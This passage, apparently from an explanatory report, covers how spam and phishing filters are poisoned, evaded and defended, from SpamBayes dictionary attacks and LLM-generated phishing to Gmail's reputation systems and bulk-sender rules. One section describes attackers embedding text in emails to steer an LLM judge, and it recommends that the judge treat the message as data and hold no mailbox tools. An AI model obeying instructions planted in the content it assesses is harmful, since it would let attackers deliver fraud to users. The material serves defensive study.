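Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages, starting with a training set of 5,000. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. An attacker who knew more about the message could keep it out of the inbox 90% of the time, though this figure is approximate because there were only 20 targets. The 300 attack messages were also equal to 6% of the original training set, much more than 1%. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed,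 SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

### Testing a message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how each new message would affect the filter before the message is added to the training set. The operator trains a small filter on 20 trusted messages, then trains another on the same 20 plus the new one. Both filters classify 50 other messages whose labels are known. The operator repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra mistakes.

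In a test with 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 dictionary-attack messages, RONI identified every attack message and rejected none of the ordinary spam. Adding a dictionary-attack message to the training data reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam message reduced it by 4.4. Any threshold between those two values separates the groups, but the researchers knew both values when they assessed the defence. A larger and more varied sample of ordinary mail might not leave such a clear gap.

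RONI could not distinguish focused-attack messages from ordinary spam. A dictionary attack changes the scores of nearly all legitimate mail, so its damage shows up in any sample of 50 messages. But a focused attack changes the score of a future message, which may share few words with the known messages. Testing on more old mail would help only if some of it resembled the target.

Nelson and colleagues also suggested choosing new thresholds each time the filter is retrained. The operator would train on half the mail and use the other half to find the scores that best separate spam from legitimate messages. If poisoning raises the scores of both kinds by a similar amount, spam will still score higher, and a higher threshold can restore much of the filter's accuracy. This is unlikely to protect the message targeted in a focused attack, because that message's score rises while most other scores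 hardly change.

### Poisoning attempts against Gmail

Attackers have also tried to poison filters in real use. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large-scale attempts against Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Unlike the SpamBayes attacks, these were meant to get malicious mail delivered. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, does not say how much they affected the filter.

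Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from any one user or small group of IP addresses. If each account could contribute only ten reports to a round of training, an attacker would need 10,000 accounts to submit 100,000 false ones. That makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, since Taylor and colleagues had already seen spammers create thousands of Gmail accounts automatically.

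A second precaution is to run the old and retrained filters on the same mail and compare their decisions before putting the new one into service. A large change could mean that someone has corrupted the training data or that the filter has correctly adapted to a major new campaign, so somebody has to examine the messages on which the two filters disagree.

Bursztein also recommends a "golden" dataset, a checked set of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify accurately before release. This test should catch a dictionary attack, because the retrained filter would block many of the set's legitimate messages. It would probably miss a focused attack for the same reason that RONI did. The set also ages, so operators have to keep adding recent messages, which have the fewest reliable labels.

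## Training on simulated attacks and using language models as filters

An operator can retrain a filter on an attack only after receiving and labelling some of its messages. Simulating attacks and training on them in advance, which researchers call adversarial training, avoids this delay. An operator can also use an LLM to judge what the sender of each message wants the reader to do, which may work on an attack nobody has seen before.

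### Training on attacks before they arrive

The operator uses a program to alter known phishing messages, then runs the current filter on the altered versions. The operator adds the ones it misses to the training set, labelled as phishing, and retrains the filter. The program then looks for versions that get past the new filter, and the cycle repeats until few get through. The adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues also accounted for attacks in advance, but it calculated the attacker's best move instead of learning from examples.

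Although every rewritten version began as phishing, someone has to check that it could still deceive a reader before it is labelled as phishing. A rewrite that loses the request for a password may be an ordinary business message, and training on it as phishing would do the same kind of damage as a dictionary attack. The simulation should also include rewritten legitimate mail. If an LLM wrote all the phishing in the training set and people wrote everything else, the filter could learn to block LLM-written mail in general.

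*MultiPhishGuard* (Xue, Spero and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to alter phishing and legitimate messages to train its filter, with the filter's mistakes guiding each new round of changes. Without this training, the filter's false positive rate rose from 2.7% to 6.0% and its recall fell from 99.8% to 98.8%, so the main benefit was fewer false alarms. The tests used ordinary messages from public collections, so they do not show how much the training would help against someone trying to evade the filter.

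### Stopping innocent words from outvoting the rest

To stop some attacks, a filter needs to combine evidence differently as well as train on more data. In a linear filter, innocent words lower the same total that suspicious words raise, so an attacker who adds enough innocent words will get spam through. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tried splitting each message into parts and treating the whole message as spam if any part looked like spam.

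Their best version sorts a message's words into three groups: words that are more common in spam, words that are more common in legitimate mail, and neutral words. If pⱼ is the probability that group j is spam, then:

P(legitimate) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.20, the message has a 2.8% chance of being legitimate. An attacker who adds innocent words until the third probability falls to zero raises that chance only to 3.5%, because the added words don't affect the suspicious group.

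Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on 36,674 emails from a 2006 collection, training on each batch and testing on the next in date order. They added innocent words to half of the spam in each test batch, and set every filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. The table shows recall in percent.

| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3 | 92.7 |
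| Message cut into two halves | 97.2 | 67.3 |
| Logistic regression | 98.6 | 56.7 |
| Support vector machine | 98.4 | 53.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4 | 50.0 |

Because only half of the spam contained added words, a recall of 50% suggests that naive Bayes missed nearly all of the altered messages. Cutting messages in half helped less than sorting the words, since a long enough block of innocent text extends into both halves. When the researchers spread the added words through the message instead of putting them at the end, the recall of the filter that cut messages in half dropped to 50.6%. Word position does not affect a filter that sorts words by type.

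Sorting the words slightly reduced recall on unaltered spam. Ignoring the innocent and neutral words completely was much worse. Added words then had no effect, but recall never exceeded 75.7% because the filter could no longer use innocent words as evidence.

The attacker in the main test did not know which words the filter used, and only about a tenth of the added words affected the score. In a harsher test, Jorgensen and colleagues added every innocent word in the filter's vocabulary to every spam message. Recall fell to about 74% for the three-group filter and 6% for logistic regression, and the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. Even in the main test, one in ten blocked messages was legitimate, which no mail service could accept. The method also protects only against added words, because no group looks like spam if a rewrite removes the suspicious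 words.

In the same study, Jorgensen and colleagues tested training on simulated attacks. Adding ten innocent words to half of the training spam restored much of the ordinary filters' recall. When they added 30 or more, the filters began to treat the added words as evidence of spam. But the words in the training and test messages came from the same list of 1,000, and the researchers warn that this kind of training works only if attackers keep using the same words. Sorting the words, by contrast, required no examples of the attack.

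### Generating new phishing to train on

LLMs can supply more varied training examples than a word list. In *PEEK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an open model, Llama 3.1, to write phishing emails, using most of a collection of 13,800 real ones from 1998 to 2021. A second network tried to distinguish Llama's emails from real phishing, which pushed Llama to write more realistic ones. The researchers then kept only the new messages that ChatGPT classified as phishing. About 85% passed, compared with 21% when Llama had no extra training. The researchers added subjects from the more unusual messages to the instructions for another round.

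Unlike the basic loop, which keeps messages that the filter misses, PEEK keeps messages that ChatGPT recognises as phishing. This check makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also discards some of the subtlest phishing, which would be the most useful for training.

Chen and colleagues retrained three existing phishing detectors on the new messages and attacked them with four automated tools. Pruthi and DeepWordBug alter characters, while TextFooler and PWWS replace words. The table shows the detectors' percentage accuracy before and after retraining.

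| Detector | No attack | Pruthi | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQ | 32 / 90 | 26 / 87 | 21 / 70 | 3 / 88 | 8 / 55 |
| ALBERT | 54 / 88 | 26 / 78 | 18 / 55 | 2 / 55 | 8 / 31 |
| RoBERTa | 54 / 91 | 52 / 87 | 46 / 77 | 30 / 72 | 37 / 55 |

According to the paper's summary, the new messages raised accuracy to over 88%, reduced sensitivity to attack by up to 70%, and kept accuracy at 70% under attack. The first figure is for unattacked mail. The second appears to be the 70-percentage-point drop in the success rate of TextFooler's attacks on SQ, from 90% to 20%. The 88% accuracy reported for SQ in that test looks like an error, because a 20% success rate implies about 71%. Accuracy under attack was at least 70% in 7 of the 12 combinations of detector and tool, and the lowest was 31%.

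Much of the detectors' improvement under attack came from learning to classify this mail, because before retraining they did badly even on unaltered messages. RoBERTa kept about 85% of its accuracy when attacked with DeepWordBug, both before and after retraining. The other two detectors kept a larger share after retraining than before, with ALBERT rising from 33% to 63%.

The quality of the simulated phishing also seems to matter. RoBERTa's accuracy under DeepWordBug was 77% after training on PEEK's messages, but 53% and 57% after training on two older sets of generated phishing. PEEK probably had an advantage because the test phishing came from the same collections that Llama had learned to imitate.

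### Whether the protection carries over

PEEK's training messages did not come from any of the four attack tools, so the results are some evidence that training on one kind of variation can help against another. But the tools changed only individual words and characters, and resistance to word replacement is a poor guide to how well a filter will handle messages that an LLM has fully rewritten. In the benchmark of ten detectors, the three that did best against synonyms all did much worse against free rewriting. The models that Afane and colleagues retrained did improve on rewritten phishing, but they were trained and tested on similar rewrites.

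Whether protection carries over to other attacks depends on what the filter learns from the simulated messages. Suppose they all come from one LLM, which uses a certain closing phrase 20 times as often in phishing as people do in legitimate mail. The phrase adds 3.0 to the log-odds score. If an attacker uses another LLM that never writes the phrase, the filter loses all of that evidence. If the filter learns instead that requests to sign in through a link are 20 times more common in phishing, that evidence survives any rewrite that keeps the request recognisable. Training on several LLMs and rewriting methods makes the filter more likely to learn features like the request, because favoured phrases vary from one LLM to the next.

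A good test would leave one LLM or rewriting method out of training, then measure recall only on messages it produced, at a fixed false positive rate. The published results for PEEK and MultiPhishGuard do not include this test. Until someone runs it, operators should expect adversarial training to work best against attacks similar to the simulated ones.

### Using a language model to judge the request

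An ordinary filter learns from labelled mail which features tend to occur in phishing. An LLM can instead answer a direct question about a message, such as whether it asks the reader to update an account through a link. Because of its general training, it can recognise such a request even in wording that no phishing collection contains. This should make an LLM harder to evade by rewording, since the attacker usually still has to ask the reader for something.

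In *Prompted Contextual Vectors for Spear-Phishing Detection*, Nahmias, Engelberg and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro seven questions about each message, on matters such as urgency, flattery, threats and suspicious links. Each model answered each question with a probability, giving 21 numbers per message. A simple classifier then compared these numbers with those of known messages and labelled the message by majority vote among the five most similar.

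The known phishing emails were all traditional ones from 1998 to 2022. The test used 333 spear-phishing emails researched and written by an automated LLM system, and 999 legitimate emails. The method caught 96% of the spear phishing and wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate mail. The same classifier caught only 4% to 63% of the spear phishing when it used standard numerical representations of the text. Most of these alternatives also raised fewer false alarms, so their recall was not measured at the same false positive rate as the method's. But the one with the highest recall was worse on both measures, with 63% recall and 9% false positives.

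Cues learned from older phishing therefore carried over to LLM-written phishing, but the test was not entirely independent. Nahmias and colleagues based some of their questions on features they had noticed in spear phishing produced by the same system, including suspiciously specific personal details. The results also don't show how well the method works on attacks written by people, as *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* points out. The legitimate mail came from old collections, and urgency and flattery may be less useful for separating phishing from current business mail, which LLMs increasingly help to write.

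### False alarms

Using an LLM's verdict directly is simpler, but it produces many false alarms. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. On 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, the models were 95%, 94% and 88% accurate. In a smaller test where 10% of the emails were phishing, between 16% and 66% of the messages they flagged were legitimate, depending on the model and the instructions.

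Changing Grok-3's instructions had a similar effect to moving a filter's threshold. When the instructions listed warning signs to look for, only 34% of the messages it flagged were phishing. When it was only told to classify the email, 71% were, but it also missed more phishing.

Hasan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rephrase 189 phishing emails that all three models had caught. The table compares the results with false positive rates from another of their tests, on 170 legitimate English emails and their translations into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. All figures are percentages.

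| Model | Rephrased phishing missed | False positives, English | False positives, average of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 2.4 | 24.1 |
| Grok-3 | 0 | 24.1 | 43.3 |

Grok-3 missed none of the rephrased phishing, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of the legitimate English mail. Its apparent resistance to rephrasing may reflect a tendency to flag too much. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged too little in English, and its advantage of fewer false alarms disappeared when the mail was translated. Machine translation may have made some of the mail look suspicious, but a service with users in many countries would still need to test each language separately.

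Even the lowest false positive rate in the table, 2.4%, is far too high for a filter that acts alone. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of them phishing, it would produce about 24,000 false alarms. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on just four mistakes.

MultiPhishGuard reduces false alarms by dividing the work among GPT-4o agents. One examines the text, another the links, and a third the headers and authentication results. The system learns how much weight to give each agent for each message. Xue and colleagues tested it on 979 phishing and 3,000 legitimate emails, including 500 known to be hard to classify because they resemble spam. The table shows percentages, and the RoBERTa model in it is a smaller transformer trained to detect phishing.

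| System | Recall | False positives, all legitimate mail | False positives, difficult mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o agent | 99.4 | 20.5 | 36.8 |
| RoBERTa | 98.4 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| MultiPhishGuard | 99.8 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| MultiPhishGuard without link checks | 98.0 | 11.3 | 26.8 |
| MultiPhishGuard without header checks | 97.1 | 5.8 | 14.4 |

The single LLM caught slightly more phishing than RoBERTa but raised four times as many false alarms. Evidence from links and headers made a large difference, although the test may exaggerate it. The phishing dated from 2007 and 2024, while much of the legitimate mail came from Enron and was older than DKIM and DMARC, so the headers may have helped the system tell the collections apart as well as recognise fraud.

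### Cost and delay

Judging a message with an LLM takes more computation than adding up word weights, though the price can be low. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared three LLMs with Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a label and a confidence value instead of written text. Jev was the fastest and cheapest of the four. It classified 1,500 emails in 174 seconds, or about 0.12 seconds each, and cost 1.5 cents per 1,000 emails.

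Jev was also the most accurate of the four. It caught 98% of the phishing but, according to the published figures, wrongly flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate emails, or 38%, so accuracy is a bigger obstacle than price. The models received only a summary of each message, including details such as the sender, subject, length and number of spelling errors. Giving them the full text might improve accuracy but would cost more.

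Raising the threshold is also difficult if a model's confidence scores are unreliable. Jev's predicted probabilities differed from the actual share of phishing by about 16 percentage points on average, and the three LLMs were less accurate still. An operator who wants to block only messages with a 99.9% chance of being phishing can't assume these probabilities are accurate.

Checking the page behind a link takes longer. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), Gemini took 2.87 seconds on average to judge a website from its address, code and a screenshot, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of legitimate sites. A GPT model wrongly flagged 2.9%, but it was slower and was uncertain about another 22%. A few seconds' delay hardly matters to the recipient, but the provider needs enough computing capacity to check all the messages that arrive at once.

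Organisations that don't want to send their mail to an outside company can run a smaller model themselves. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) found that most of the small models it tested classified between 56% and 89% of websites correctly, and that buying the hardware pays off only if it is used heavily for a long time.

One compromise is to use an LLM only for messages that cheaper checks cannot settle. If those checks settle 99% of a million messages, the LLM classifies only 10,000, which cuts its cost by 99%. False alarms will probably not fall as much, because the remaining messages are the difficult ones. The single GPT-4o agent wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary legitimate mail from one collection, but 36.8% of the difficult legitimate mail. If nearly all of the 10,000 messages were legitimate, the higher rate would produce about 3,600 false alarms. An LLM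 used this way is therefore more useful for adding warnings or prioritising messages for an analyst than for blocking mail.

### Limiting what the judge can do

Attackers can include text in an email to steer an LLM judge. The operator should therefore have the LLM treat the whole message as data to assess, never as instructions. Since no LLM follows this rule perfectly, the system around it should also limit the damage from a wrong answer. The operator can restrict the judge to a few fixed labels, as Jev is, and give it no access to the mailbox or to any tool that can send, delete or forward mail. A manipulated verdict can then only cause a missed message, and the attacker gains even less if the judge cannot release messages that other checks have blocked.

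### When honest and fraudulent requests use the same words

One spear-phishing email that got past Nahmias and colleagues' method looked like an ordinary business conversation, with no obvious pressure or flattery. Its only suspicious feature was a shortened link. When prompted to rate how suspicious the link was, GPT-3.5 output 0, GPT-4 output 0.5 and Gemini Pro output 0.8. Many honest senders also use shortened links, so none of these ratings is clearly wrong.

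A fraudulent payment request may contain even less evidence. Suppose a supplier changes banks and emails its customers the new account details. A criminal who obtains one of these emails can send the same text to another customer with a different account number. Nothing in the message shows who owns the account. Because the wording is equally likely in the honest and fraudulent versions, it adds zero (ln 1) to the log-odds score. If one in 1,000 such requests is fraudulent, the probability of fraud is still one in 1,000 after the filter analyses the text. Blocking them all would stop 999 honest requests for each fraudulent one.

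Better training data or a more capable LLM can't solve this problem. The two messages differ in whether the supplier really sent the request and whether the account belongs to the supplier, and establishing those facts requires identity checks and other evidence from outside the message.

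## Judging senders, links and accounts as well as words

When the wording of a payment request doesn't show whether the supplier really sent it, a filter can still check how the sender has behaved before. Spammers need machines and domains to send from, usually a website for recipients to visit, and often accounts on a large mail service. They have to buy these things, steal them, or keep them in good standing for long enough to use them. Rewording a message with an LLM costs a fraction of a cent but doesn't give a new domain a good record.

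Gmail has relied on such records for about 20 years. Hearn (2014), who worked on Gmail's anti-abuse team for about four and a half years, explains how this came about in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*. Spammers could easily evade rules that searched for particular words by randomising the text. The rules also made odd mistakes, such as blocking mail for an Italian woman because the end of her first name and the start of her surname spelled the name of a drug. Shared lists of abusive IP addresses worked better, because spammers had paid for the addresses they lost. But the people who ran the lists constantly argued with bulk mailers about what counted as spam. Gmail avoided these arguments by letting its users decide.

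### How a sender gets a score

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail identifies the domain that sent a message and looks up that domain's reputation, a score from 0 for a domain that sends only spam to 100 for one that sends none. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a summary of the paper, gives an example in which Gmail treats everything from a domain below 5 as spam, delivers everything from a domain above 80, and uses a statistical filter for the rest. Most senders scored below 5 or above 80, so Gmail could classify their mail without analysing the text. *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007) quotes Taylor's figure for eBay, whose signed mail scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to treat the company as a trusted sender.

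The scores combine the filter's automatic decisions with users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam". Hearn says the clicks count for much more, which lets users correct the filter's mistakes. Most of the evidence in a sender's favour comes from people who receive a message and don't report it.

Each score is a moving average, so it changes as new verdicts arrive. A simple version is:

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × verdict

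A domain's score is a running average of the verdicts on its messages, where a wanted message counts as 100, spam counts as 0, and each new verdict has weight w. Suppose a domain with a score of 90 starts to send only spam. Its score falls below 5 after 57 verdicts if w is 0.05, but after 288 if w is 0.01. A larger weight stops spam sooner, but it also makes mistaken verdicts more harmful to honest senders. Three mistaken spam verdicts in a row lower a score of 90 to 77 if w is 0.05, but only to 87 if w is 0.01.

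### Why scores have to change quickly

A domain that has never sent mail has no reputation score. Hearn argues that the filter has to let a new domain's first messages through, because otherwise recipients could never show whether they want them. Spammers can exploit this by sending a whole campaign before the domain has a score.

Gmail's first version calculated reputations in batches and took hours to reach a stable score. By 2007, when Taylor and colleagues described the system, it updated scores continuously. Hearn thought even three minutes would be too slow. A spammer who sends 10,000 messages a minute can send 1.8 million in three hours and 30,000 in three minutes.

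Updating a reputation is still much quicker than retraining a filter. The operator doesn't have to collect a new training set or test a new model, because each verdict changes only a few numbers.

### How one reused element exposes a campaign

Google later extended the system to score other features of a message, including the domains in its links. Bad scores also spread between features that appear together. If mail from an unknown IP address contains a link with a bad reputation, the address gets a bad reputation too, and an address with a bad reputation can lower the score of a new link.

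Suppose a spammer sends from 100 new IP addresses and varies the text and the sending domain, but every message links to the same shop. Reports about the first few messages lower the shop's score. The filter can then block the rest of the campaign, as in the earlier example of pooled reports, and also lower the scores of the 100 addresses that sent the link, so the spammer can't use them to advertise a different shop the next day.

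Each feature that the filter scores is one more thing the spammer has to change. If a spammer changes each feature successfully 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will change all 10 of 10 features in 60% of batches. With 30 features, that falls to 21%. Hearn adds that Google keeps many of the features secret, so spammers don't know everything they have to change.

*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, a study by university researchers and Barracuda, found that one IP address on Amazon's cloud sent 1,324 phishing emails under 388 different From addresses in January 2021. A filter that scored the IP address could have combined the evidence from all 1,324 emails, while one that scored only From addresses would have had an average of three or four emails per address.

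Spammers have also tried to make good scores spread to their own domains. *Dec 17* (Mueller, 2015) reports a pattern that Fastmail, a smaller mail service, saw many times. A spammer would send a message or two from a new domain through reputable providers, then a stream of mail from the same domain through other machines, apparently so that some of the providers' good reputation would pass to the domain before users reported it. Fastmail found a countermeasure, but Mueller does not describe it. A system that lets bad reputations spread more easily than good ones would be less exposed to this trick, but it would also be harder on honest newcomers.

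### The contest over links

Hearn describes links as critical in the fight against spam, because a spammer has to get buyers to a shop however the message is worded. When filters began to block known bad links, spammers disguised the addresses and asked readers to reassemble them. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't, and spammers' profits fell. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, this disguise would have a high cost because it loses customers.

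Spammers then registered random domains in bulk, preferring endings that were cheap or free. The reputations of whole endings, such as .cc, collapsed, which presumably hurt legitimate sites using them.

As registrars cracked down, spammers moved to trusted sites where anyone could publish a page, such as blog hosts and link shorteners. A filter can't block every link to a popular blog host without blocking a lot of legitimate mail. Spammers also broke into ordinary websites, but these were less useful because few appeared in enough legitimate mail to have a strong reputation.

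When spammers put pages on a trusted site, the site's owner can do more about it than a filter can. Google connected its spam filter to its own hosting services, which then removed a page automatically once its reputation fell. The first versions were too slow, and Hearn worked on one that removed pages in real time. Removing a page also protects people who use other mail services, whereas lowering its reputation score protects only people whose filter uses that score.

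### Raising the price of an account

Free webmail accounts gave spammers another way to benefit from someone else's good reputation. Other services could hardly block all mail from Google, and Taylor and colleagues noted that mail from an established service also passed SPF and DKIM. Gmail was especially useful to spammers because it did not include the user's IP address in messages sent from its website.

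*Abuse at scale* (Hearn, 2012) reports that spam rose to more than half of Gmail's outgoing mail within months of the service opening to the public in 2006. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, gave little protection because teams of people would solve 1,000 for $1. Google built a separate filter for sign-ups and required phone verification for suspicious accounts.

Google used the prices that account sellers charged as a measure of its success. Gmail accounts cost about $25 per 1,000 when this work began. By 2012, phone-verified accounts usually cost $120 to $150 per 1,000. Hotmail accounts still cost only $10 per 1,000 in 2014.

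Hearn concluded that the higher price made bulk spam uneconomic. Graham's estimate of at most 15 responses per million messages allows a rough check. If a provider closes each account after 100 messages, a spammer needs 10,000 accounts to send a million.

| Price per 1,000 accounts | Accounts for a million messages | Cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (Hotmail, 2014) | $100 | About $7 |
| $25 (Gmail, at first) | $250 | About $17 |
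| $120–150 (Gmail, 2012) | $1,200–1,500 | $80–100 |

Few products sold through spam could cover a cost of $80 per response. Google could not push the price up indefinitely, because beyond a certain point it becomes profitable to buy SIM cards in bulk to pass phone verification.

The price of an account does little to deter business email compromise, because the average reported loss is hundreds of thousands of times as large.

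As new accounts became expensive, some spammers began stealing existing ones. A stolen account has a good record and contacts who may trust its owner. From April 2010, attackers were trying more than a million sets of login details on Google accounts every day and getting into more than 100,000 accounts. Google responded by assessing the risk of each login. Its system handled 60,000 to 100,000 logins per second, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If that rate applied to all logins, the system would have wrongly flagged at least 60 a second, so it could reasonably ask for further proof of identity but not lock people out.

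According to Hearn's slides, this largely ended hijacking through Gmail's website within two years. Hearn led the project, so this is an insider's account, but the study of phishing networks gives it some support. Among more than 800,000 phishing emails that reached company mailboxes in 2020 and early 2021, fewer than 50 came from the published address ranges of Gmail or Outlook. The researchers suggest that the providers' controls on outgoing mail could be the reason. They counted only phishing emails with links, so the figure doesn't cover fraudulent requests sent from stolen accounts without links.

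### False votes

Reputation systems need many users, so accounts have to be free, and spammers can open accounts and vote for their own mail. Suppose 1,000 recipients report mail from a domain as spam. If every vote counted equally, 4,000 false "not spam" votes would make 80% of the votes favourable. At $150 per 1,000 accounts and one vote per account, those false votes would cost $600.

Spammers can also cast these votes from hijacked accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using automated programs to vote from compromised accounts, which let them keep using their IP addresses for longer. The later attempts to poison Gmail with false reports used the same idea.

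Ramachandran and colleagues grouped accounts to find those casting suspicious votes. They identified 1.1 million accounts that were probably compromised, nearly ten times as many as existing grouping methods designed to find spam-sending accounts. The false positive rate was 0.17%. At that rate, the method would wrongly flag 170,000 of every 100 million honest accounts, so ignoring the suspicious votes is safer than closing the accounts.

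### The McColo shutdown

Taking spammers' machines offline can reduce spam overnight, but spammers can replace the machines. On 11 November 2008, the Californian hosting company McColo lost its internet connection, which disabled the controllers of six major botnets (networks of infected computers that criminals operate remotely). Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, reports that spam volume fell by 70%, then rose by 156% by late January. If Google measured that rise from the low point, spam was back to about 77% of its old level. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam volume later recovered completely.

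Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) asked whether the spam that disappeared after the McColo shutdown had been hard to block in the first place. Clayton confirmed the drop in volume at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, but found that it affected some detection methods much more than others. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) adds that some methods became less effective after the shutdown.

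A change in the mix of spam can produce this result. Suppose a filter catches 99% of botnet spam and 80% of other spam, and that 700 of every 1,000 spam messages come from the botnets that went offline. Before the shutdown, the filter misses 7 botnet messages and 60 others. Afterwards it misses only the 60. Total spam falls by 70%, but recipients see only about 10% less. The filter's recall drops from 93.3% to 80%, even though the filter is unchanged and no spammer has adapted to it. Hearn's view that botnet spam was the easiest kind to filter fits this explanation.

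### What authentication proves

A sender's reputation is useful only if spammers can't pose as that sender. SPF, DKIM and DMARC make this harder by tying a message to a domain, but passing these checks doesn't show that the sender is honest. A criminal may own the domain or have taken over an honest person's account.

Early supporters of authentication expected spammers to use it. Wong included a section on deployment by spammers in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, which lists publishing SPF records and buying domains. eWeek argued that spammers who did this were helping the filters, because complaints would then count against the spammers' own domains.

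Passing or failing authentication is weak evidence by itself. In Taylor's 2006 data, Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam, partly by guessing which machines belonged to a domain. Authentication therefore lowered a message's spam score by only 0.6, and its absence raised the score by 0.8. In the January 2020 data from the study of phishing networks, 30.0% of clean mail and 10.4% of phishing passed DMARC. A failure added only 0.2 to the score, because most clean mail failed too. These figures cover only delivered mail, and filters had probably removed some cruder forgeries.

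A failed authentication check is much stronger evidence of phishing when nearly all honest senders authenticate their mail. If 95% of legitimate mail and 50% of phishing passed, a failure would add 2.3 to the natural log-odds that a message is phishing. But voluntary adoption was slow. *Lazy Gatekeepers (2025)* reviews earlier surveys that found SPF records at only about 45% to 54% of the most popular domains.

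Adoption can be much faster when it is compulsory. *The Coverage Gap (2026)* describes a 2017 order that required US federal agencies to adopt DMARC and ask receivers to reject mail that failed. Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* notes that the 2026 version of the standard lets a domain's owner set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, so that a forger can't simply invent one.

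### The rules for bulk senders

Large mail services can require anyone who emails their users to authenticate their messages. Kumaran (2023) reports in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that after Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, its users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. Kumaran also announced stricter rules for bulk senders, arguing that attackers can hide among poorly configured bulk mail. Yahoo adopted the rules as well.

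The rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require these senders to:

- set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, with a From domain that matches the SPF or DKIM domain;
- let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click;
- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that mail from subdomains counts towards the 5,000, so a sender can't avoid the rules by dividing mail among them. A domain that reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently. The providers have tightened enforcement in stages:

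| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gmail's requirements for bulk senders take effect |
| April 2024 | Gmail gradually begins to reject mail that breaks them |
| June 2024 | Senders above the 0.3% limit lose access to help with delivery problems |
| May 2025 | Microsoft starts to enforce its own rules |
| November 2025 | Gmail steps up temporary and permanent rejections |

The April date comes from a Google statement in HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the November change affected enforcement, not the requirements. The requirements were still the same at the end of November 2026, according to *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026), a marketing article that also gives the date for Microsoft.

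*Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users* (2024), mundo1phone's repost of an article by the journalist Davey Winder, reports Google's figures for the first year. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders began to follow best practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages remained.

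These figures are good evidence that many senders complied, but they don't show that less phishing reached inboxes. The count of unauthenticated mail falls by the same amount whether a shop or a spammer sets up DKIM. The 35% fall in reported scams over the 2024 holiday period doesn't show that the sender rules reduced phishing either, because Google credits the fall to a range of new security features, including new AI models.

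The rules also leave some gaps. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", in which the domain's owner asks receivers to take no action against messages that fail DMARC checks. A spear phisher who sends 20 messages a day is far below the bulk limit. The rules also do not cover mail to Google Workspace accounts, which organisations use, so they do not directly protect those accounts from business email compromise.

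### Attackers with a good name

Reputation works best against senders that deliver little except bad mail. In the study of phishing networks, 200 IP addresses sent about half of the phishing and less than 1% of the clean mail. Blocking those addresses would have been very effective, but only if an operator could identify them in time. Phishing made up at least 2% of the mail from each of 132 networks in at least one of the three months studied. Only 26 of those networks reached that level in more than one month, so a fixed blocklist would soon have been out of date.

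Phishing from trusted cloud services is harder to block. Amazon and Microsoft networks sent 31% of the phishing in the study. One Microsoft network sent 11,839 phishing emails in January 2021, along with about 15.3 million clean ones. Blocking that network would have stopped roughly 1,300 clean emails for every phishing email.

Researchers built a detector that tracked how much phishing each network had recently sent. Over four and a half months in Barracuda's live service, it found 3% to 5% more attacks than the company's existing detectors. The improvement was modest, but it was measured on current mail, while attackers were free to change networks.

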